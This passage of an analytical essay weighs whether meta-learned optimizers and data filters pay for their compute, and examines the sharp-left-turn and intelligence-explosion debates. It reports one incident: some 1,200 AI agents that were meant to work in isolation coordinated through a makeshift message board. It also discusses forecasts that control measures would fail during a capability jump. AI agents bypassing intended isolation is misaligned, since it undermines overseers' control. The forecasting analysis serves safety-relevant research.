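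Transfer is therefore the main constraint at present. Compute becomes a constraint again when a developer tries to improve transfer by meta-training on larger models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so at 20 tokens per weight, a full training run (an unroll) of a model with 1 billion weights takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A tenth of Grok 4's compute would be enough for about 400,000 of these unrolls, or 1,000 outer updates with 400 unrolls each. It would be enough for about 4,000 unrolls at 10 billion weights, and only about 40 at 100 billion.

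A frontier developer therefore has enough compute to meta-train an optimizer on models with a billion weights, at least 40 times the size of nearly all the models in VeLO's meta-training. Nobody has published an attempt. The optimizer would still have to transfer from a billion weights to a trillion, but that is a much smaller jump than VeLO would have to make.

### What it costs to check transfer

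A developer would want to test a new method at increasing sizes before using it for an expensive run. Suppose the developer runs both the new method and the old one at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final run's compute. These six tests use 22% as much compute as the final run, so the multiplier must exceed 1.22 to make up for them. Leaving out the largest pair lowers the threshold to 1.02, but then the final run is a hundred times larger than any test.

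For a single run, then, a 10% gain isn't worth checking at a tenth of full size. But if ten runs of the same size share the compute used for all six tests, the threshold falls back to about 1.02.

A search can also be a good bet when it will probably fail. If it has a probability $q$ of finding a method with multiplier $m$, and the developer otherwise uses the old method, it pays on average when

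$$(1-f)\,[1+q(m-1)]>1$$

A search that uses a tenth of the compute budget and could double what the rest can accomplish is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in nine. This assumes that each extra unit of compute is equally valuable, but a company in a close race might care more about avoiding a failed search.

### Developers already pay for search

A large training run without any search is an artificial baseline. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%, over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

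Putting OpenAI's share into the first formula would give $f=0.904$ and require a multiplier above 10, but this would be misleading because much of the research also benefits later models. The shares also measure spending, not compute, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, most of the spending clearly goes to something other than the final run.

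This gives an outer loop another way to pay for itself: it can replace some of the experiments that people direct. Suppose either approach would take the same fraction $f$ of the budget. The outer loop would produce a multiplier of $m_o$ and the researchers' own experiments one of $m_h$. The final run gets $(1-f)C$ either way, so the cost cancels out and the condition is simply

$$m_o>m_h$$

This is a hard test because human-led research has been doing well. McCandlish attributes many recent gains at Anthropic to better algorithms. The commenter on backslashN's thread guesses that the methods Anthropic introduced in 2026 have a combined multiplier of about 3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller rivals, despite training on more data than any earlier model. Some observers suspect it lacked the other companies' algorithmic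 improvements.

Language models that search for training methods have an advantage here, because they can take over human-led experiments a few at a time. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all of that compute had gone to finding one better training method, the method would have needed a multiplier of 1.14 to justify the search. The 12% probably includes a lot of other work, though.

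### Scoring whole lifetimes of learning

Small trials can't help if the quality that matters appears only after a long period of learning. An outer loop selecting for learners that can master a profession over several years might need years to score each candidate, as evolution did. Two of the estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors cover this case. The report used quantities from biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

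The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is an estimate of the total computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while human intelligence evolved. Cotra estimated that the animals alive at a typical time together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Multiplying that rate by roughly a billion years, or on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds, gives the total.

The genome anchor is far lower, at about 10³³ FLOP. Here the outer loop has to learn roughly as much information as the human genome contains, about 750 megabytes, and gets feedback only after a long stretch of the inner learner's life. For example, a learner that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a year uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to GPT-3's training compute. 10³³ FLOP would be enough for about 3 billion such lifetimes.

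Cotra gave each of these two anchors a weight of only 10% and put most of the rest on more ordinary ways of training neural networks. The genome anchor is 2 million times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, developers would reach the genome anchor in about nine years and the evolution anchor in about 20. These figures are not forecasts, because sustaining that growth would require enormous increases in spending and electricity.

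If a whole-lifetime search takes 3 billion lifetimes and the final learner runs for only one, the break-even formula requires a multiplier above 3 billion, which is larger than any plausible saving. Such a search makes sense only if it finds a kind of learner that a single run of any feasible size would miss, or if a vast number of copies use the result.

In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo explored the more generous end of this range by asking what people could have built in 2020 with a trillion times as much compute. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is 300 times the genome anchor but far below the evolution anchor. One of his five proposals was a version of evolution that uses less compute by taking shortcuts nature could not. Others were enlarged versions of GPT and of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Kokotajlo argued that something on the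 list would probably work, so forecasters should take seriously the chance that transformative AI needs less than 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

The essay is a good argument against treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a requirement. It supports two-level training in particular less, because several of its proposals don't depend on an outer loop designing the learner. The compute budget it considers is also about 600 million times Grok 4's.

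### How much information the outer loop gets

Byrnes also argues, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that the outer loop would get far too little information to design an unfamiliar learning algorithm from nothing. If each inner run has to build an understanding of the world from scratch, Byrnes expects it to last at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. Over a realistic project, the outer loop would then receive only dozens of bits, which is enough to choose settings within a family of algorithms that people designed. Byrnes also expects that programmers would inspect each slow run and fix what went wrong, instead of waiting for the outer loop to do it.

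Running many lifetimes in parallel helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 candidates for a month, keeps the best, and runs 1,000 variations of it the next month. Choosing one candidate from 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so five years of monthly selection would supply about 600. In reply to a commenter, Byrnes guessed that specifying how the regions of the neocortex connect might take hundreds or low thousands of bits. By that guess, the search could make real progress on the wiring of a brain-like system, but people would still have to supply the learning algorithm.

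Another commenter objected that a 2021 automated search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues had already invented temporal-difference learning, the bootstrapping method behind many reinforcement learning rules. Byrnes replied that the formula it found contained at most 104 bits and was embedded in probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a search space that included the known method.

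In a third reply, the commenter accepts that meta-learning had made weak progress but would not conclude that the approach will never work. The commenter would instead raise the compute estimate for fully learned systems from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10³³, or from 20 times Grok 4's training compute to 2 million times.

The strongest answer to Byrnes is that backpropagation through the inner run gives the outer loop a derivative for every meta-parameter, whereas evolution gets only the outcome of each life. TabPFN's outer loop found its learning procedure through backpropagation, but its inner runs were very short. Such derivatives are not usable over whole lifetimes, so Byrnes's argument still has force for runs that long.

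Language models offer another way around the problem because they can make good proposals, and a few bits of feedback can be enough to choose among them. These proposals mostly recombine what people already know, so this approach is less likely to produce the wholly unfamiliar algorithm Byrnes had in mind.

Byrnes also claims that a learning algorithm buried in a network's weights might run orders of magnitude more slowly than the same algorithm in ordinary code, because the network has to emulate operations such as sorting by multiplying matrices. One commenter expected the overhead to be well under tenfold for nearly any useful algorithm, provided people choose an architecture that suits the hardware. A learned method with a tenfold overhead would need a multiplier ten times higher before overhead to compensate.

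### Tasks, simulators and delayed scores

An outer loop also needs a large supply of suitable tasks, like TabPFN's artificial tables or DiscoRL's games. Mathematics and programming are the closest equivalents for language models, since a computer can produce many problems and check the answers. Work that depends on a laboratory experiment or a customer's reaction is much less suitable, because more chips would not make the results arrive sooner.

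Slow feedback limits how often the outer loop can revise its method, even when tasks are plentiful. An outer loop that waits for a three-month training run to finish can make four revisions a year. It could make about 400 if the loss after the first 1% of the run reliably predicted the final result.

There is some reason for optimism about early scores, since Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. An outer loop that optimizes pretraining loss would get its scores sooner but might select a model that gains less from reinforcement learning. A loss from early in the run can also favour the wrong step size,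 as Wu and colleagues showed.

### DataRater: learning which text to keep

A 2025 system from Google DeepMind, DataRater, avoids several of these problems by leaving the optimizer and architecture alone. Its outer loop learns which training data are worth using. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a transformer with 50 million weights to give each piece of text $x_i$ a rating $r_\theta(x_i)$. The inner model then trains on a weighted gradient:

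$$g=\sum_i \frac{e^{r_\theta(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r_\theta(x_j)}}\,\nabla_w\,\ell(x_i;w)$$

Higher-rated text has more influence on the update, and the weights in each batch add up to 1. The outer loop measures the inner model's loss on separate text and sends gradients back through the inner updates to improve the ratings. After meta-training, DataRater discards the lowest-rated text in each batch.

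Meta-training used eight inner models with 400 million weights each. The researchers restarted these models periodically so that the outer loop would train on different stages of learning. They backpropagated through only two inner updates. Using up to eight updates gave very similar results, so short-horizon bias seems to have little effect on this task. This is plausibly because garbled text is bad for a model at almost any stage, whereas the best step size changes during training.

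The researchers trained new models on the filtered text. At 1 billion weights, DataRater cut the compute needed to match ordinary training by up to 46.6%, after subtracting the cost of rating the text. This is a multiplier of 1.87. Meta-training took about 58.4% as much compute as one such run, which the 46.6% does not include. For a single model, the total is

$$0.534+0.584=1.118$$

times the compute of an ordinary run, so DataRater loses. For two models the total is 1.652 runs instead of 2, and it wins. It would also pay for itself on one larger run if the multiplier held.

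Transfer looks good over the range that Calian and colleagues tested. They used each DataRater on models with 50 million to 1 billion weights, and 73 of 84 results improved. The best fraction of text to discard was the same at every size, so a developer could choose it on the smallest model. Such transfer keeps $s$ small. However, the largest model tested was only 2.5 times the size of the inner models, a far smaller step than Celo2's.

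The gain also depended on the quality of the text. The Pile, a large and lightly filtered collection, improved most clearly when DataRater discarded 75% of it. On C4, which was already strictly filtered, discarding only 10% worked best, and the improvements were small. Some models trained on C4 after DataRater filtered it never matched the baseline on certain tests. Frontier developers already filter their data carefully, so their multiplier is probably closer to the C4 result than to 1.87. DataRater might help them more with new kinds of data that nobody yet knows how to filter, such as synthetic text.

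### When text runs short

Scarce text would make better learning rules more valuable. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, summarizes an Epoch AI study that put the stock of good-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, this stock would suit a model with 15 trillion weights, and training it would take

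$$6\times(1.5\times10^{13})\times(3\times10^{14})=2.7\times10^{28}\text{ FLOP}$$

This limit is 54 times Grok 4's training compute, or about two and a half years of growth at the recent rate. Developers who use more tokens per weight would run short of text sooner. At 60 tokens per weight, the limit is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Beyond this point, a developer can only use additional compute to repeat old text, generate new text or train a larger model on the same text, each of which may help less than fresh text would have. If so, diverting compute to an outer loop sacrifices less than the fraction $f$ suggests. In the extreme case, where more compute would not improve the ordinary run at all, any search that improves learning gives a net benefit.

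The most valuable discovery would be a method that learns more from each token. If a method needed half as many tokens, a model could learn as much from 300 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 600 trillion. Developers could then make good use of a model twice as large, and their largest useful training run would match one with about four times as much compute under the old method. Most of the learned optimizers in earlier sections were built to reach a lower loss in fewer steps on fresh data, and their designers did not test them on many passes over the same text.

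DataRater doesn't solve this problem, and on poor data it uses up text faster. If it discards 75% of the data, it reads four tokens for every one used in training. Even if the model then needed half as many training steps, the run would use twice as much raw text. That is worthwhile only when unfiltered text is plentiful.

### Observable signs

Each condition would leave evidence that outsiders could look for.

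| Condition | Sign that it holds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The search is affordable | Meta-training uses under 1% of a frontier run's compute | Met, even on the highest estimate for VeLO, against Grok 4's run |
| The gain transfers | A lead over well-tuned Muon holds from 1 billion to 100 billion weights | Celo2 with ELO lost its lead by 1.3 billion |
| Early scores are reliable | Small or short runs rank methods in the same order as full runs | Good for DataRater up to 1 billion weights, poor for learned step sizes |
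| Tasks are plentiful | Rules trained on generated tasks beat human-designed ones on real tasks | Met for tables, not for language-model training |
| The outer loop can design, not just tune | A search finds a useful learning algorithm that was not in its designers' search space | Partly met by TabPFN and DiscoRL, both with short windows for the outer gradient |
| Text is the bottleneck | Developers repeat their best text many times and compare methods by loss per token | Forecast to begin between 2026 and 2032 |

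Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. This would help outsiders estimate $f$, but it would not reveal $m$, which the published attempts have failed on.

Any frontier developer could run the test of transfer. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one run with a learned optimizer and one with Muon would together use about 0.5% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The two runs would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours on GPUs that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40% of that speed. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the prices Denain and Wu assume, they would cost between $2.5 million and $5 million before any tuning. Few university groups could pay for that, which may be one reason the published comparisons stop at around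 a billion weights.

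## What a shift would mean for sudden jumps in capability

A learned optimizer could beat Muon on a model with 100 billion weights without causing a sudden jump in capability, because a modest saving in compute is equivalent to only a few months of ordinary progress. People who expect a much larger jump are usually thinking of human evolution.

### The argument from evolution

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that some AI system would eventually generalize far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive skills. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the methods that had kept the system under control to fail at the same time.

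The evidence comes from human history. People reached the Moon even though natural selection never favored building rockets. Once humans had machines, the records for how fast and how high any animal had traveled, and how much cargo it had carried, rose very sharply. Soares does not assume that an AI would have to redesign itself, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

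In this comparison, evolution is the outer loop and learning within a lifetime is the inner loop. Applied to AI, the argument is that training will produce an inner learner that picks up abilities much faster than training could instill them directly. If so, a working inner learner would matter far more than any compute multiplier measured so far.

### Pope's answer

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another version of *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, accepts that human abilities jumped but explains the jump by a peculiarity of evolution. The argument has five steps:

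1. Brains learn far faster than evolution does. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.
2. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died. Only small changes in the species' genes carried over.
3. Culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.
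4. Brains themselves improved smoothly. The jump came when their learning began to accumulate, and it did not require a sudden improvement in the brain.
5. AI developers do not train models this way. They put their compute into one large model instead of millions of short-lived learners, so they have no billionfold reserve to release.

Pope supports the fifth step with the record of architecture search and meta-learning. MAML used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and Raghu and colleagues then removed nearly all the inner loop with little loss of performance. Later attempts fit the same pattern. VeLO's longest inner runs had 200,000 steps, 1/6,000 of Pope's figure for a brain.

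Developers discard old models, but Pope points out that each new one uses so much more compute that recycling the old ones would gain little. If every model used five times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used a quarter as much as the newest. Recycling them perfectly would therefore multiply the newest model's effective compute by 1.25.

One of Pope's supporting guesses now looks wrong. He doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used in the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Much of that compute went to work other than tuning, but even if all of it had been wasted, redirecting it to final runs would have increased their compute only about tenfold.

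Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump in capability, because neither would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

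### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the human jump has to count as evidence, because people would surely think a jump in AI less likely if civilization had crept forward over millions of years. Pope replied that if culture alone was almost certain to cause the human jump, the jump was just as likely with or without a general law of learning systems that causes such jumps. Seeing it should then not change the odds of such a law.

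That reasoning is sound, but it requires near-certainty that culture alone would have produced the jump. Someone who gives that a 50% chance, and thinks a general law would have guaranteed the jump, should double their odds on the law. That is still a modest update for a forecast that often rests on this one example.

Mowshowitz also argued that AI systems doing AI research would resemble humans working out how to teach one another, and that the result would be sharp enough to count as a "sharp left turn." Pope answered that a fast takeoff is not a sharp left turn unless earlier safety measures also fail. They disagree less about speed than they appear to.

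Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, which Byrnes had already argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. But he thinks Pope explains only how ideas spread. Lasting progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they have a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improves with practice.

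In Byrnes's account, the public models of early 2025 did not do this to any significant degree. They had reliable judges only in areas such as games and formal proofs, and they did not retain what they worked out in a conversation. He expects a future system to combine all the ingredients, and guesses that the transition will take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years. He notes that human progress has not levelled off. A single release of stored-up learning would explain why the human jump began, but not why it continues.

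A commenter on Byrnes's review expects capabilities to keep growing fairly smoothly unless AI systems begin improving themselves. Byrnes bluntly paraphrases this as the claim that there has been no sharp left turn yet, so there never will be. The smooth record so far is good evidence about models built in the same way, but much weaker evidence about a kind of learner that nobody has built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed over a similar point, using the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an example. Yudkowsky argued that earlier machines did not fly and then one did, and that nobody could have predicted when from trends in the history of transport. Flight did little for travel until long after 1903, which fits Christiano's view that the first version of a technology is usually poor and that the technology changes the world only after years of investment.

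TabPFN is the best example of two-level training to compare with this, and it supports Christiano's view, because the tables it could handle grew larger over four years and several versions. But TabPFN had established competitors and public benchmarks, so anyone could follow its progress. A learner inside one company's unreleased model might be much further developed by the time outsiders first see it.

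### How well Pope's premises fit current systems

Language models now reason at length before they answer, which makes them look more like evolution's inner learners. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If reinforcement learning scored such a run only at the end, there would be one score for about 500,000 inner steps. That is more than VeLO's 200,000 steps, but only about 1/2,400 of Pope's 1.2 billion.

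The resemblance is also incomplete in a way that supports Pope's argument. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of every token in the reasoning, so a useful trick the model finds while reasoning can go straight into its weights. Evolution could not copy what an animal learned into its genes. The next training run also starts from the improved model rather than from random weights.

His argument is weaker on memory. Agents can keep notes in files, but otherwise most models lose what they work out in a conversation once it ends, and even SEAL gradually forgot earlier material. In this respect a deployed model is a little like an animal before culture, which could pass on little of what it learned.

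A rough calculation shows how much learning might be going to waste. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A year's output would be 12 times the estimated world stock of good-quality text. But if, as Pope assumed for culture, only one token in 10,000 was worth keeping, it would add about 0.1% to that stock. The discarded learning is therefore not a billionfold reserve, though it could be valuable, especially where it covers things nobody has written down.

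Developers have been passing learning from one generation of models to the next for years. Chan and colleagues describe how models in mathematics and coding attempt problems and learn from their successful attempts. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Culture let early humans accumulate learning across generations, when almost none had accumulated before. AI developers always had some ways to carry learning forward and have added others gradually, which leaves less room for a sudden jump.

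### A one-off gain

Suppose an outer loop finds a better way to train, and the improvement stops there. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it normally grows $g$-fold a year, a compute multiplier of $m$ is worth

$$\text{years of progress}=\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

A value of 3 for $g$ is on the slow side. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports gives combined growth of about 32-fold a year.

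| Compute multiplier | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6.3 | Years at g = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (best new optimizer, on small models) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 (Primer) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

A given discovery makes a smaller jump, measured in years of progress, when the field is already moving faster. If a discontinuity means a jump of at least three years of progress, it takes a multiplier of 27 at the slowest of these rates, about 250 at the middle one and about 32,000 at the fastest. The multipliers researchers have measured for language models are 3 or less. A frontier developer could adopt every method with a multiplier in that range and still fall well short of a discontinuity, unless the gains combined unusually well.

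A learned method might instead gain more as models grow. Suppose its multiplier doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, the multiplier would rise by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and 3-fold annual growth would become nearly 5-fold. Progress would be faster, without a single jump.

Two things could make a one-off gain abrupt. The method might work only above a certain size, much as Kirsch and colleagues' transformers could handle new tasks only after training on thousands of others. Or a company might develop several improvements in secret and release them together, so that outsiders would see a single jump. Testing at intermediate sizes would smooth the gain, because each test would produce a usable model and give the idea a chance to leak. The earliest public sign would probably be a lead that widened with model size, or a company that kept beating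 rivals with similar compute.

### Learning that accumulates across copies

The closest AI equivalent of human culture would be a system whose copies learn on the job and pool what they learn. AI has an advantage over people because developers can copy weights exactly, while people have to teach each other. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with tenfold uncertainty in either direction, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones. If each added one ten-thousandth of a day's learning to a common store, the store would gain 2,000 researcher-days of learning every day.

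A crude, unplanned form of pooling has already appeared. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board. They shared information, but the board did not change their weights or improve the next model.

Pooled learning is useful only if the system can tell good lessons from bad ones. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes the simplest version of the process, in which a model produces many outputs, a judge picks the best, and the next model trains on those. The models can keep improving this way as long as the judge's scores track real quality. In chess they always do, because the rules settle who won. In most fields the scores eventually drift away from quality and the improvement stops. Few people can reliably tell, for example, which of two scientific theories or military strategies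 is better.

Byrnes thinks this overstates how much of a limit outside data is. Researchers with good judgment get far more out of the same number of experiments, and the data they need is often already in published papers. The evidence on whether AI has such judgment is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising ideas after weak experiments.

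Accumulating experience would raise capability most abruptly if the last obstacle were a single technical problem, such as forgetting. Millions of copies are already at work, so a method that merged their experience into one set of weights could be applied to all of them within weeks. Progress would be slower if much of that experience were repetitive, wrong or useful to only one customer, or if the results of the work took months to arrive. Before any large jump, people should notice that a copy with six months on a job does clearly better than a fresh copy of the same model, or that a model keeps improving between releases. These signs should appear first in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers.

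*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats the whole dispute between Pope and Byrnes as one about how long a learner runs without close supervision. Developers partly control this. They can merge experience every night, or inspect it first and merge it every few months. The second choice would turn one large change into a series of smaller ones that people could test.

### An outer loop that improves itself

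VeLO failed when Metz and colleagues tried to use it this way, and language models that do AI research are now a more serious candidate. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that fully automating this research could cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress from better algorithms and data without more chips.

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Software quality $A$ grows according to

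$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the amount of research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more labour, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with $c$ constant. Progress speeds up if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and fades if it is below.

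*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the best available estimates. Its central values of $r$ in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although in two of the three the 90% range extends below 1. With the average values of $\lambda$ (1.40) and $\beta$ (1.01), each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, compared with 40 months at a steady pace. By the end, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

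These figures leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments. According to an automated summary posted with Ho and Whitfill's article, including it cuts the returns to about a third of their value, which puts them below 1. Dividing $\lambda$ by three, with everything else unchanged, makes each doubling take 46% longer than the one before, so the same nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

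So the answer depends mainly on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the amount of compute caps research output, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion.

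The record of two-level training shows how far small experiments can be trusted. Those experiments were misleading for optimizers, whose speedups shrank as models grew, but worked well for DataRater's filtering of text. If most valuable improvements behave like optimizers, automated researchers will need more compute for experiments as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that an explosion would be impossible in that case.

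Research also includes tasks that AI can't yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let AI do more kinds of research task from improvements that get more work out of each chip. Greater efficiency alone leaves the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need people, while broader ability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, so each task has fewer AI workers. In this model, sustaining an intelligence explosion requires both kinds of improvement.

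### The time one cycle takes

A smooth equation leaves out the time it takes to put each improvement into use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. If the equation $dA/dt=kA^r$ held exactly with $r$ above 1, $A$ would become infinite at a definite date. (Ord's $r$ is the exponent itself, not the ratio $\lambda/\beta$.) Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time stays fixed, however large the improvements become. The generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

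Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\log A$$

then $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. Economists' usual formula skips this possibility because it considers only powers of $A$. For a forecaster the practical difference is that such growth could be extremely rapid and still leave each generation of models time to appear, be tested and do some work.

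The generation time matters even in Chan and colleagues' moderate scenario. Its third doubling takes about 2.6 months and its ninth about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run, the acceleration would stall almost at once. Developers could avoid this by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, making several gains in one run, or training more efficiently to finish sooner. Nobody has good evidence on how much these methods can help.

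Researchers therefore disagree about how large the effect would be. Davidson, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute or compute for experiments. AI systems might also become good at research without improving as much at anything else. METR's researchers did not find the evidence for any of these outcomes overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

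An outer loop of this kind would produce the most abrupt jump if AI took over the last human tasks while small, quick experiments still predicted results at large scale. Long training runs and costly experiments would slow it. The best early measure would be how long training efficiency takes to double with compute held constant. A single speed-up isn't enough to show that progress can sustain itself. METR found one at Anthropic, but compute was growing throughout. Several doublings in a row, each quicker than the last, would be much stronger evidence.

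Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report this pace, along with how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Frequent reporting would matter because an annual report could miss most of the warning. With their central estimates, the pace of progress first doubles a little over nine months after full automation, and reaches ten times its original level less than eight months after that.
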